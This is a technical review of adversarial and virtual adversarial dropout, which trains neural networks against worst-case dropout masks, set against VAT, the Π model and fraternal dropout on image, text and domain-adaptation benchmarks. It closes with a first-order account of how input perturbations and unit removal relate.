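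In an example with two features, the values are 4 and 0.1, both weights are 0.5, and the error is 1. With δ = 0.1, adversarial training gives a loss of 1.1² = 1.21, and both features contribute equally to the increase in error. Adversarial dropout with k = 1 removes the first feature, which raises the error to 3 and the loss to 9. If the first feature were 0.4 and the error still 1, the adversarial training loss would remain 1.21, but the dropout loss would fall to 1.44.

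Changing a feature's units affects the penalty from adversarial training but not the one from adversarial dropout. Expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies xⱼ by 100, so the same predictor needs a weight 100 times smaller. The adversarial dropout penalty stays the same because the product xⱼwⱼ does, but the adversarial training penalty on that weight falls by a factor of 100 unless someone adjusts δ. This matters for hidden units, which have no natural scale. A ReLU network can double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing its output. This rescaling changes how much a fixed budget of activation noise can affect the output, but not how much a flip budget can.

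Random dropout also has an exact penalty in this model. With the usual rescaling, the expected loss is

e² + (p/(1−p)) · Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ²

Like adversarial dropout, random dropout penalises the size of each feature's contribution, but it covers all the features and doesn't depend on the error e. The middle term of adversarial dropout is proportional to |e|, so it penalises examples more heavily when the model already fits them badly.

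In the regression model, FGSM finds the true worst perturbation because it changes every feature in the direction that moves the error further from zero, but the first-order search for a mask can miss the worst one. Suppose the error is 0.1 and two features contribute 1 and −3 to the prediction. Their influence scores are −0.2 and 0.6, so the search removes the first feature, and the loss rises from 0.01 to 1.21. Removing the second instead would have moved the error past zero to −2.9 and raised the loss to 8.41. This can happen whenever the error is small compared with the contributions of individual features, as it often is in a well-fitted model.

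### An ordering of regularisers

A regulariser is a term added to the loss during training to discourage overfitting. Park and colleagues place their regulariser above two others that also compare a network's outputs under different masks.

The first goes back to what Ma and colleagues call the inference gap, the difference between the full network's output at test time and the average output of the thinned networks. The two agree exactly if everything above the masks is linear, apart from added constants, which is not true of a useful deep network. Ma and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap for deep networks. It levels off with depth if the steepness of each layer times the probability of keeping a unit is below 1, and grows exponentially if that product is above 1. To control the gap directly, they add a penalty for the difference between the full network and a randomly thinned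 one. Park and colleagues write it in general form, with f(x) for the full network's output, as

R(expectation-linear) = average over m of D[ f(x), f(x, m) ]

The other regulariser comes from Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Fraternal Dropout*. They run two copies of a recurrent network with the same weights and different random masks, train both on the true labels and penalise the difference between their outputs:

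R(fraternal dropout) = average over m₁ and m₂ of D[ f(x, m₁), f(x, m₂) ]

This is close to the Π model, which applies the label loss to only one of the two passes. Żołna and colleagues show that when D is the squared L2 distance, the penalty equals twice the variance of the output over random masks, summed over the output's entries.

For adversarial dropout, Park and colleagues take the full network as the base mask and its output as the target, so R(adversarial dropout) is D[ f(x), f(x, m*) ]. They then prove that

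¼ R(fraternal dropout) ≤ R(expectation-linear) ≤ R(adversarial dropout)

The left-hand inequality holds because two outputs that are both close to f(x) must be close to each other. Under squared L2 distance the factor could even be ½, because the expectation-linear penalty equals the variance of the output plus the squared distance between the mean output and f(x). The penalty is therefore at least the variance, which is half the fraternal penalty.

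The right-hand inequality relies on the fact that an average can't exceed a maximum. This applies only if the maximum covers every mask in the average, so Park and colleagues state the condition that the random masks must lie within the flip budget. In their experiment with pixel-by-pixel digits, the layer has 100 units, the budget is 3% and the random-dropout baseline uses a dropout rate of 0.1. A random mask drops 10 units on average, and only about 0.8% of random masks drop three or fewer. Even the literal L2 reading of the budget, which would allow nine flips, covers only 45% of random masks. As a rule, the budget has to be comfortably larger than the dropout rate for the condition to hold, but here the budget is less than a third of the dropout rate.

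So the ordering does not show that adversarial dropout was the stronger regulariser in this experiment, or that lowering its penalty also lowered the other two penalties. The ordering also depends on using the exact worst-case mask, which the search only approximates.

Even where the ordering holds, a larger penalty does not necessarily lower clean error. Żołna and colleagues compared fraternal and expectation-linear dropout on a small language model and found that they generalised about equally well, though fraternal dropout converged faster. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know in advance which regulariser suits a given task, and they expect the one with the largest penalty to be robust but slow to learn. Yet they also suggest that the ordering may explain adversarial dropout's better results on text.

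Another result in the same paper needs no such condition. If the base mask is random and D is the squared L2 distance, the average adversarial penalty equals

Var[f(x, b)] + Var[f(x, m*)] − 2 Cov[f(x, b), f(x, m*)] + ‖mean of f(x, b) − mean of f(x, m*)‖²

where the variances and covariance are sums over the output's entries. For two independent random masks, the covariance and the difference in means are both zero, which leaves twice the variance, the fraternal penalty. Adversarial dropout adds pressure for the outputs to move together as the base mask changes, and for their means to agree. Park and colleagues note that pulling the means together can raise the training error, since the damaged network performs worse, but they expect it to reduce overfitting.

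### Clean error on images

Park and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They trained each network eight times on MNIST and five times on each of the other two. The table gives results from their own runs with every training image labelled. In the rows marked "own output", the target for the worst-case mask is the network's output under the base mask instead of the true label, as in the version for unlabelled data. The ordinary loss still uses the labels. KL divergence and squared error are two choices for D.

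| Training method | MNIST error (%) | SVHN error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random dropout only | 0.53 ± 0.03 | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial training on inputs | 0.51 ± 0.03 | not reported | not reported |
| Π model | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 2.53 ± 0.05 | 5.77 ± 0.11 |
| VAT | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 2.69 ± 0.04 | 5.65 ± 0.17 |
| Adversarial dropout, true label | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 2.46 ± 0.05 | 5.46 ± 0.16 |
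| Adversarial dropout, own output, KL divergence | 0.47 ± 0.01 | 2.31 ± 0.01 | 5.27 ± 0.10 |
| Adversarial dropout, own output, squared error | 0.46 ± 0.02 | 2.37 ± 0.03 | 5.24 ± 0.12 |
| Own output, KL divergence, plus VAT | not reported | 2.23 ± 0.03 | 4.40 ± 0.12 |
| Own output, squared error, plus VAT | not reported | 2.34 ± 0.05 | 4.73 ± 0.04 |

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, adversarial dropout with true labels made about 46 errors, compared with 53 for random dropout and 50 for the Π model. If the ± figures are standard deviations, random starting weights alone are unlikely to explain gaps of this size over eight runs. But all the runs used the same test set, and a different sample of images could easily change a count of about 50 errors by seven or so. Comparing the methods on the same images removes some of that uncertainty, but a difference of four to seven errors is still very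 weak evidence that adversarial dropout is better.

The evidence on CIFAR-10 is weaker for the version with true labels. It beats VAT by 0.19 points, about the same as the spread of each method's runs. It beats the Π model by 0.31 points in Park and colleagues' own runs, but the difference would be only 0.10 using the 5.56% that Laine and Aila had reported for the Π model. No CIFAR-10 or SVHN run used random dropout alone, so the only direct comparison with dropout on images uses the seven MNIST digits.

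Using the network's own output as the target worked better than using the true label on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, even though every label was available. The paper doesn't explain why. It may be because the true-label version trains the network to give the right answer without its most useful units, while the other version only trains it to match an output that may itself be uncertain.

Combining adversarial dropout with VAT gave the largest gain, lowering the CIFAR-10 error to 4.40%. This is 0.87 points below adversarial dropout alone with the same D and 1.25 points below VAT alone, so the two methods seem to correct partly different mistakes. Park and colleagues left out newer network designs such as ResNet and DenseNet to compare training methods on a fixed architecture. All of these results are from 2017 and 2018 and are for clean, unattacked images.

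### Recurrent networks and language models

In their recurrent experiments, Park and colleagues used the labels only in the ordinary loss. Their digit classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory, and it processed each MNIST image as a sequence of 784 pixels. The main comparison was with variational dropout, which uses one random mask for the whole sequence. They trained each version ten times.

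Without dropout, the clean error was 1.018%. Variational dropout reduced it to 0.721 ± 0.111%, fraternal dropout to 0.720 ± 0.061%, and adversarial dropout with two rounds of scoring to 0.644 ± 0.046%. Random masks prevented about 30 errors in 10,000, and choosing the masks adversarially prevented about eight more. When the pixels were shuffled, variational dropout cut the error from 9.924% to 5.218%, and adversarial dropout cut it to 5.030%. Random removal accounted for most of the improvement in both tasks, especially the second. The spread between runs was smaller with adversarial dropout than with variational dropout, at less than half in the first task and about half in the second.

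Park and colleagues also trained language models, which predict each word of a text from the words before it. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 56 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 56 equally likely words. They started from AWD-LSTM, a three-layer recurrent model that already uses DropConnect, a variant of dropout that removes individual weights instead of units. The adversarial masks could change up to 6% of the entries on the recurrent connections.

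| Test perplexity (lower is better) | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWD-LSTM | 57.3 or 58.3 | 65.8 |
| With fraternal dropout | 56.8 | 64.1 |
| With adversarial dropout | 56.4 ± 0.2 | 63.4 ± 0.2 |

For AWD-LSTM on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, Żołna and colleagues report a perplexity of 57.3, while Park and colleagues report 58.3 with the same validation score. Park and colleagues' figure may be a copying error, because Żołna and colleagues' table lists 58.3 for a different model on the line above. With 57.3 as the baseline, adversarial dropout lowers perplexity by 0.9 instead of 1.9, and fraternal dropout had already achieved more than half of that 0.9 reduction.

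Random starting weights also matter at this scale. Żołna and colleagues trained the baseline ten times without the final fine-tuning stage and got an average test perplexity of 58.32, with a best run of 58.05. Fraternal dropout reached 58.0 under the same conditions, only just better than the baseline's best run. On WikiText-2, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, Żołna and colleagues could do only one run. Adversarial dropout improved on fraternal dropout by 0.7 there, more than the spread Park and colleagues report, but the single fraternal run gives no spread for comparison. Żołna and colleagues claimed the best results of their time on both benchmarks, while Park and colleagues claimed only an improvement on the earlier models in their comparison. The models had 24 and 34 million weights, and much larger networks of a different design have since replaced them.

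### Changes inside the networks

To see how the masks affect individual units, Park and colleagues trained two autoencoders with 256 ReLU units on MNIST, one with random dropout at a rate of 0.5 and one that added the adversarial term with λ = 0.2. The two reconstructed test images about equally well. With random dropout alone, the visualised weights of some units were plain black squares, which they interpret as dead filters, units that output zero for many different inputs. With adversarial dropout, there were no black squares.

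They also recorded activations on 1,000 test images. The network trained with adversarial dropout had fewer strongly active units and lower average activations than those trained with random dropout or no dropout. They conclude that its activity is sparser, meaning that only a few units respond strongly to any one image. This is compatible with fewer dead filters, since each unit can respond to a few images and stay inactive on the rest. Low activations alone don't prove sparsity, because a network can shrink a unit's activation and enlarge its outgoing weights to compensate. The paper shows histograms but doesn't count active units. The autoencoder had a flip budget of 30%, compared with 0.5% and 5% in the image classifiers, so the same changes may not occur in the networks that produced the error rates.

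Park and colleagues' test on the recurrent digit classifier gives more direct evidence. They applied 500 random and 500 searched masks to networks trained with variational, fraternal and adversarial dropout. Fraternal dropout never trains on a worst-case mask, but it gave higher accuracy than variational dropout under both kinds of mask, and its accuracy varied less under the random ones. Adversarial dropout, which trains against a few bad masks, improved accuracy further under both kinds, so this training also helped with ordinary random masks.

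The searched masks in this test came from the same procedure and budget used to train the adversarial network. Networks trained on FGSM examples can resist FGSM and still fail under PGD, and the adversarial network may similarly have learned to resist only the masks that this search finds. Its better accuracy under random masks is evidence against that explanation but can't rule it out, because random masks seldom include the worst combinations. It would be fairer to test the network with a different search, or with every mask of up to three flips.

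Park and colleagues also averaged the worst-case masks over all the test images after each pass through the training data, to see which units the search removed most often. It repeatedly removed the same few units with the other training methods, but with adversarial dropout the removals were spread evenly over the layer. They take this as a sign that previously useless units had begun to contribute. The even spread suggests that the network no longer depended on a small group of units for most images. It could also arise if the influence scores had become so small and similar that their order was mostly noise, and the average masks alone can't distinguish these explanations.

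## Training with worst-case masks on unlabelled data

Park and colleagues designed virtual adversarial dropout for unlabelled images. The method uses the network's own prediction in place of the missing label. It searches for the dropout mask that changes this prediction most, then trains the network so that the mask changes it less.

### Two outputs for one input

For an input x, the program draws a base mask b and computes the output f(x, b). Algorithm 1 then looks within the flip budget for the mask m* whose output is furthest from f(x, b), and the loss is

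−log f(x, b)[y] + λ · D[ f(x, b), f(x, m*) ]

where the first term applies only if x has a label.

Suppose the network gives an unlabelled photograph a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog under the base mask. Another random mask might give 0.68 and 0.32, while the search finds a mask that gives 0.4 and 0.6. With KL divergence as D, the penalty is 0.001 for the random mask and 0.184 for the searched one. If the program holds the base-mask output fixed, the size of the gradient for each class's score equals the difference between the two masks' probabilities for that class. This is 0.02 for the random mask and 0.3 for the searched one, which is fifteen times as large.

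The Π model and VAT also penalise the difference between two outputs for the same example.

| | Π model | VAT | Virtual adversarial dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First output | f(x, m₁) | f(x) | f(x, b) |
| Second output | f(x, m₂) | f(x + r*) | f(x, m*) |
| What changes | the mask | the input | the mask |
| Choice of the change | random | by search | by search |
| Limit on the change | none beyond the dropout rate | ε | the flip budget δ |

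Park and colleagues call their method a special case of the Π model in which a search picks one of the two masks. The masks are also much closer together than in the Π model, since on MNIST the search can flip at most 10 of the 2,048 entries.

In Park and colleagues' notation, VAT computes its target with a frozen copy of the weights, but the formula for virtual adversarial dropout has no frozen copy. Taken literally, the formula means that training changes both outputs, so the output under the base mask also moves toward the output under the worst-case mask.

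Other methods search for the worst disturbance to hidden activations or weights. *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Consistency Training* (2020) applies VAT to hidden activations, adding a small vector to them instead of removing units. The search takes little computation because it runs only through a small decoder above that layer. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that looks for the worst change to the network's weights and connections.

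### The cluster assumption

All these penalties discourage inconsistent predictions, but a network's predictions can be consistent and still be wrong. The penalties help only under the cluster assumption, which is that examples in a cluster mostly share a class, so the boundary between classes should lie in the sparse regions between clusters.

Consistency training moves the decision boundary towards regions with few examples, because this reduces the total penalty. A small disturbance often changes the prediction for an example near the boundary but rarely for one far from it, so the penalty depends mostly on how many examples lie near the boundary. Miyato and colleagues show this with VAT on artificial two-dimensional data, using a network with 50 hidden units. Early in training, the network split single clusters between classes, and the penalty was very high along those splits. In a similar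 toy problem in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), both the Π model and VAT found the correct boundary.

A mask serves the same purpose as VAT, which moves the example while the decision boundary stays fixed. Removing units from the upper part of the network moves the boundary instead and leaves the example's features unchanged. The penalty is large for every example that the boundary crosses.

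The assumption can fail. If animal photographs cluster by background rather than by species, consistency training will teach the network to distinguish backgrounds reliably. Ouali and colleagues warn that a classifier can get worse when the data don't fit the assumption.

### Wrong targets

Even with well-separated clusters, the network may give a whole cluster the wrong class. If the photograph in the example above shows a dog, the prediction under the base mask was wrong, and the search for the largest change has found a mask under which the prediction is right. Training then pushes the right prediction towards the wrong one. A random mask would have done much less harm, because its output was almost the same as the target.

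If the consistency term outweighs the loss on labelled examples, the network keeps reproducing its own mistakes and stops learning anything new, which Ouali and colleagues call confirmation bias. Miyato and colleagues defend using the network's own predictions as targets by arguing that these should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples, but that is also when unlabelled data are needed least.

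Gradually raising the weight of the consistency term reduces the danger, since the labelled examples then shape the early predictions. Ouali and colleagues also suggest choosing better disturbances or getting the targets from a better network. Worst-case masks are an example of the first remedy, but choosing a different mask cannot show whether the target is right. Mean Teacher uses the second remedy, computing the targets with a running average of the network's weights over many training steps, which makes the targets more stable. Ouali and colleagues propose using such targets with VAT, and the same targets could be used just as easily with virtual adversarial dropout.

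### Clean error on images

Park and colleagues kept 1,000 labels for MNIST and SVHN and 4,000 for CIFAR-10, and used the remaining training images without labels. The table gives the results of their own runs.

| Training method | MNIST error (%) | SVHN error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random dropout only | 2.99 ± 0.23 | not reported | not reported |
| Π model | 1.00 ± 0.08 | 4.35 ± 0.04 | 12.62 ± 0.29 |
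| VAT | 1.35 ± 0.14 | 3.74 ± 0.09 | 11.96 ± 0.10 |
| Virtual adversarial dropout, KL divergence | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 4.16 ± 0.08 | 11.68 ± 0.19 |
| Virtual adversarial dropout, squared error | 0.99 ± 0.09 | 4.26 ± 0.14 | 11.32 ± 0.11 |
| KL divergence, plus VAT | not reported | 3.55 ± 0.05 | 10.07 ± 0.11 |
| Squared error, plus VAT | not reported | 3.55 ± 0.07 | 9.22 ± 0.10 |

On MNIST, virtual adversarial dropout made one error fewer than the Π model in 10,000 images, a negligible difference. Both made about 200 fewer errors than random dropout alone, so almost all the benefit came from training for consistency, and choosing the worst mask added no measurable benefit. However, flipping ten chosen entries in a mask worked as well as the Π model's two unrelated random masks.

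On SVHN, virtual adversarial dropout beat the Π model by 0.19 points, but VAT alone beat both. On CIFAR-10, the better of the two dropout versions beat VAT by 0.64 points, but that lead depends on which VAT result is used. Park and colleagues' table also lists the 10.55% error that Miyato and colleagues had published, which is lower than either dropout version reached without VAT. That figure may not be for plain VAT, because Miyato and colleagues attribute their best results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 to a version with an extra term that rewards confident predictions. The same table lists an error of 11.29% for an earlier method by Sajjadi and colleagues, based on random transformations and disturbances, which is practically the same as virtual adversarial dropout.

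Worst-case masks don't seem especially suited to unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, they removed about 10% of the Π model's errors with 4,000 labels and about 9% with all 50,000. On SVHN, they removed about 4% with few labels and 9% with all of them.

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* calls for comparisons that use the same network for every method, include a well-tuned baseline trained on the labelled examples alone, and vary the number of labels. Park and colleagues ran the Π model and VAT themselves, which helps with the first point. But they report no labelled-only baseline for SVHN or CIFAR-10, and they test each dataset with a single, small number of labels.

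### Adding VAT

Using both penalties gave the lowest error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 the error was 9.22%, nearly a fifth lower than with virtual adversarial dropout alone. On SVHN the combination made about 5% fewer errors than VAT alone. Park and colleagues conclude that the two methods are complementary.

The CIFAR-10 result is evidence that worst-case masks and worst-case input changes don't expose exactly the same weakness. If they did, training against one should leave little for the other to correct. But the combined loss also has one more penalty than either method alone, and a stronger push for consistency of any kind might have helped. Two useful controls would be combining VAT with the Π model, which would add random masks instead of worst-case ones, and doubling the weight of a single penalty.

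The choice of D had a large effect too. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the combination did 0.85 points better with squared error than with KL divergence, but with all the labels it did 0.33 points better with KL divergence. These gaps are as large as most of the differences between methods, and quoting only the better version slightly overstates how well the combination does.

Clean error is indirect evidence about a network's weaknesses. A more informative test would be to train one network with VAT and search for masks that damage it, then train another with virtual adversarial dropout and attack its inputs. If each network remained vulnerable to the attack it wasn't trained on, the two weaknesses would be at least partly separate.

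### Film and product reviews

Park and colleagues (2019) repeat the comparison on text, using IMDB film reviews and Elec reviews of electronic products. Each network is an LSTM that first learns to predict the next word and then to classify reviews as positive or negative. The first stage needs no labels, so even the baseline could learn from unlabelled text. VAT can't change a word by a small amount, so it adds its disturbance to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words inside the network.

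| Training method | IMDB error (%) | Elec error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM with dropout on the embeddings | 7.164 ± 0.070 | 6.155 ± 0.092 |
| Variational dropout | 7.042 ± 0.059 | 6.114 ± 0.074 |
| Expectation-linear dropout | 6.358 ± 0.065 | 5.734 ± 0.052 |
| Fraternal dropout | 6.349 ± 0.060 | 5.785 ± 0.085 |
| Adversarial dropout, K = 2 | 6.005 ± 0.043 | 5.603 ± 0.049 |
| VAT | 5.914 ± 0.051 | 5.610 ± 0.045 |
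| Adversarial dropout, K = 2, plus VAT | 5.687 ± 0.068 | 5.621 ± 0.058 |

These results separate the benefit of consistency from that of searching for the worst mask more clearly than the image results do. Ordinary random masks barely helped. Penalising disagreement between random masks, as fraternal and expectation-linear dropout do, lowered the IMDB error by about 0.8 points, and searching for the worst mask lowered it by another 0.34. On Elec, the corresponding reductions were 0.42 and 0.13 points. Consistency under random masks accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total gain on both datasets.

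Park and colleagues emphasise the IMDB result, where the two penalties together reached an error of 5.687%, 0.23 points below VAT alone. On Elec, the combination was no better than either method alone, and all three results lie within 0.02 points of each other. A lower error on Elec was possible, since Park and colleagues also cite 5.40% from earlier work by Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, though the comparison is rough because Park and colleagues removed some duplicated reviews from the training data. If the two penalties do correct different weaknesses, correcting both doesn't always reduce clean error more than correcting one.

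### Unlabelled images from another domain

In the experiments described so far, the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same source. *Drop to Adapt* addresses domain adaptation, where the sources differ. The labelled images might be computer renderings, for example, and the unlabelled ones real photographs. A network trained only on the renderings often places its class boundaries in the middle of clusters of photographs. Lee and colleagues use worst-case masks to move the boundaries out of these clusters.

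Their loss has one term for the labelled images and three for the unlabelled ones:

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ · (D_features + D_classifier) + λ₂ · entropy + λ₃ · VAT

D_features and D_classifier are both KL divergences between the network's output under a random mask and its output under a worst-case mask. The worst-case mask for D_features removes whole channels in the lower, convolutional part of the network, and the one for D_classifier removes single units in the fully connected layers above. In Lee and colleagues' geometric explanation, a mask in the lower part pushes an image's features across the decision boundary, and training responds by moving the boundary away from them. A mask in the upper part moves the boundary, and training responds by moving the features away from it. Both responses happen together, since a single update changes all the weights.

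The entropy term, −Σ p log p over the classes, is smallest when the network puts all its probability on one class. Minimising it also pushes images away from the decision boundary, whether or not they are on the correct side.

On small images, the method did very well with digits. A network trained on SVHN alone classified 76.5% of MNIST digits correctly. *Drop to Adapt* raised this to 99.4%, the same as two earlier methods and close to the 99.6% of a network trained on labelled MNIST images. The method did less well when transferring from STL, a small set of object photographs, to CIFAR-10, where it reached 72.8% and the best earlier method reached 76.4%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled images, because their method starts with poor boundaries if the network can't learn the labelled domain well.

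The main test used VisDA-2017, which has about 152,000 labelled renderings of objects in 12 classes and 55,000 unlabelled photographs. Lee and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101, and also tested the parts of the loss separately.

| Penalties on the photographs | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-101 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0 | 50.8 |
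| VAT | 67.1 | 73.2 |
| Channel masks | 72.5 | 76.4 |
| Unit masks | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Channel and unit masks | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Channel masks and VAT | 73.1 | 80.5 |
| Unit masks and VAT | 75.4 | 81.2 |
| All three | 76.2 | 81.5 |

Every row except the first includes the entropy term. No row uses that term alone, and none uses a consistency penalty with random masks. So the increase from 50.8% to 77.0% is due to the unit masks and the entropy term together, and the table doesn't show how much the search for the worst mask added.

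In ResNet-101, adding VAT to unit masks gains 4.2 points, while adding channel masks gains 0.4. This comparison controls for the number of penalties, which the CIFAR-10 experiment did not, and the result fits the idea that input changes and unit removal correct different mistakes. In ResNet-50, though, VAT adds only 0.7 points and channel masks add 0.3, so the extra benefit from VAT seems to depend heavily on the network.

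Some classes also did badly even when the average improved. With the full method, ResNet-50 recognised only 3.3% of knives, slightly fewer than with no adaptation, while its average over all classes rose by 30 points. One would expect this if the network misclassified most knives at first and the penalties then made it more confident in those predictions. But ResNet-101 started with 1.4% of knives correct and finished with 81.0%, so low initial accuracy on a class doesn't always prevent a large improvement.

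Lee and colleagues also trained a network to label every pixel of real street scenes, using labelled images from a video game. Adaptation raised the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes, from 24.8% to 35.8%. Most of the common classes improved a great deal, but the overlap for bicycles stayed at zero.

### A similar name for a different method

Saito, Ushiku and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Dropout Regularization*, tackled the same adaptation problem with a method whose name is easily confused with adversarial dropout. Their method draws both masks at random instead of searching for them, and uses the classifier itself as the adversary.

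The network consists of a feature generator and, above it, a classifier. The classifier processes each unlabelled image once under each of two random masks, and its sensitivity is the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over both directions. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Train both parts on the labelled images.
2. Hold the generator fixed and train the classifier to raise its sensitivity on the unlabelled images, while still classifying the labelled ones correctly.
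3. Hold the classifier fixed and train the generator to lower that sensitivity. In the digit experiments, this step runs four times for each batch.

The classifier's predictions under different masks disagree most easily for images near a boundary. The generator can avoid the disagreement only by producing features further from the boundary. The third step also includes an entropy term that is meant to spread the images evenly over the classes. As printed, the term makes the prediction for each image less certain, but an even spread only requires the average prediction to be even.

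The classifier's units therefore have to differ, or the two masks would give the same output. Virtual adversarial dropout has the opposite effect, making units redundant enough that dropping a few changes the output little. In a toy experiment with five units in the last hidden layer, three units learned nearly the same boundary without adaptation; with adaptation, three learned clearly different ones. Saito and colleagues note that their approach runs contrary to training on adversarial examples. Because the classifier ends up too sensitive to noise, they train a second one on the finished features to use in its place.

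On the transfer from SVHN to MNIST, the second classifier raised accuracy from 67.1% to 94.1 ± 1.4%. A baseline that used entropy instead of disagreement between masks reached 93.7 ± 2.1%, so dropout made no clear difference on this task. It mattered much more on VisDA-2017, where ResNet-101 reached 74.8% with the full method and 57.0% with the entropy baseline.

Lee and colleagues drew on this work but replaced the hostile classifier with a mask search, so their method needs no alternating steps or second classifier. Their result of 81.5% is 6.7 points higher than that of Saito and colleagues, but it includes VAT. With unit masks and the entropy term alone, they reached 77.0%, which is only 2.2 points higher.

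Saito and colleagues also tried their method on partly labelled data from a single domain, adding a network that generates artificial images. The classifier learned to be stable on real unlabelled images and sensitive on artificial ones. Its clean error on SVHN was 6.26%, lower than that of the earlier methods they list. On CIFAR-10 it was 19.63%, which was worse than the 17.99% of the best earlier method. Saito and colleagues used different networks from Park and colleagues and compared only methods without image augmentation, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

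### Semi-supervised learning in 2025 and 2026

The 9.22% error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was the lowest among the methods that Park and colleagues compared, all of them on similar convolutional networks. Methods based on strong image augmentation have since achieved much lower error. An early one, Unsupervised Data Augmentation, disturbs images during consistency training with realistic changes, such as altered colours or geometry. *SemiOccam* (2025), a paper on image recognition from very few labels, cites later methods including FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch. FixMatch combines consistency with a confidence threshold, so that the network trains only on its more certain predictions. The threshold is meant to reduce the problem of wrong targets, which searching for a worse mask does not address.

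Worst-case masks are no longer prominent in this field. *Co-Training with Active Contrastive Learning and Meta-Pseudo-Labeling on 2D Projections* (2025) lists the Π model, Mean Teacher, VAT and Unsupervised Data Augmentation as the well-known consistency methods. *SuperCM* (2025) describes the first three. Random masks are still in use. *Exploring Token-Level Augmentation in Vision Transformer for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies ordinary dropout between the two halves of its network and trains two branches to agree.

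Ouali and colleagues think VAT and adversarial dropout are less appealing because both need extra passes to find the worst disturbance. This objection is stronger for VAT, whose search runs through the whole network, than for masks near the output, where the search repeats only the last layer or two. A more likely reason to prefer augmentation is that it adds knowledge about images. Someone who knows that a mirrored cat is still a cat can build this into the training, whereas a mask search uses only what the network has already learned.

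Work on graphs still uses the worst-case approach. One example is the learned edge masks of Bhattacharya and Manwani (2026). *Why Node-wise Gates Fail Without Labels* (2026) trains a network without labels on generated disturbances that approximate the worst local change to a graph. It justifies this by noting that the loss under the worst disturbance in a set is at least the average loss under any mixture of disturbances from that set. The paper adds that this bound does not prove that its training makes a network more robust.

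## Why input perturbations and unit removal exploit related weaknesses

Changing an input and removing hidden units both damage a classifier by altering the activations that reach the upper part of the network. To first order, the damage in both cases depends on how sensitive the loss is to each unit. But the two attacks can alter the activations in different ways, so a network that withstands one may have no resistance to the other.

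### Both effects to first order

The comparison is a direct application of the chain rule, not a published result. Write gᵢ for ∂L/∂hᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes with the activation of unit i. Removing the unit changes the loss by about

−hᵢ · gᵢ

which is minus the unit's influence score. An input perturbation r changes the unit's activation by about ∇ₓhᵢ · r, where ∇ₓhᵢ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the input. It acts on all the units at once, so the loss changes by about

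Σᵢ gᵢ · (∇ₓhᵢ · r)

In both formulas, gᵢ multiplies a change in activation. Removing units lowers the activations of a limited number of chosen units to zero. An input perturbation can raise or lower every unit's activation, but the changes can't be chosen independently because the lower layers make them depend on one another.

A unit with a small gᵢ isn't necessarily safe, because rescaling its activation and outgoing weights changes gᵢ but not the result of either formula. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained networks on perturbed hidden activations instead of perturbed inputs. Unbounded activations grew very large during training, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect, and perturbing the input usually worked better. Szegedy and colleagues had found it more useful to perturb the higher layers, but they used sigmoid units, whose outputs can't grow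 this way because they stay between 0 and 1.

### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large effect. The effects of removing hidden units can add up in the same way. When units are removed at random, the effects largely cancel because some units support the correct class and others oppose it. A worst-case search removes only units that support the correct class, so the effects accumulate.

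Random networks make it possible to work out both effects. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

f(x) = (1/√H) · Σᵢ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

with H hidden units, random incoming weights wᵢ, outgoing signs aᵢ of +1 or −1, and a nonlinear function ψ. The sign of f is the predicted class. If the input has d entries and length √d, then f and its gradient both have a size of about 1. The gradient also stays nearly constant over distances much shorter than √d. A single gradient step with a length of about 1 is therefore very likely to change the sign of f. For an input with 10,000 entries, that is about 1% of its length. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis.

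The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of removing units, though the paper doesn't include this estimate. With 10,000 ReLU units, the output typically has a magnitude of about 0.7, and each unit contributes its activation divided by 100. Removing the 25 units that contribute most to the current class changes the output by about 0.7, enough to reverse a typical prediction. Removing 25 units at random changes it by only about 0.035. With a million units, reversing a typical prediction would require removing about 200 of the top contributors. A wider network can therefore lose more units, though a smaller share of them, before it fails. However, the length of the adversarial perturbation doesn't grow with H, at least while H is not exponentially large in d.

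Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. But if the depth of a random network grows fast enough with the size of the input, the network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Mądry and colleagues found that larger successful perturbations line up less well with the gradient, which suggests that trained networks are nearly linear only over short distances.

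Another explanation is geometric and relies on isoperimetry, which implies that in many dimensions, most points in a large region lie close to its edge. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) argues that this explains how common adversarial examples are, but not why a method as simple as FGSM can find them. Near-linearity explains both how common they are and why FGSM can find them.

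### What removal misses

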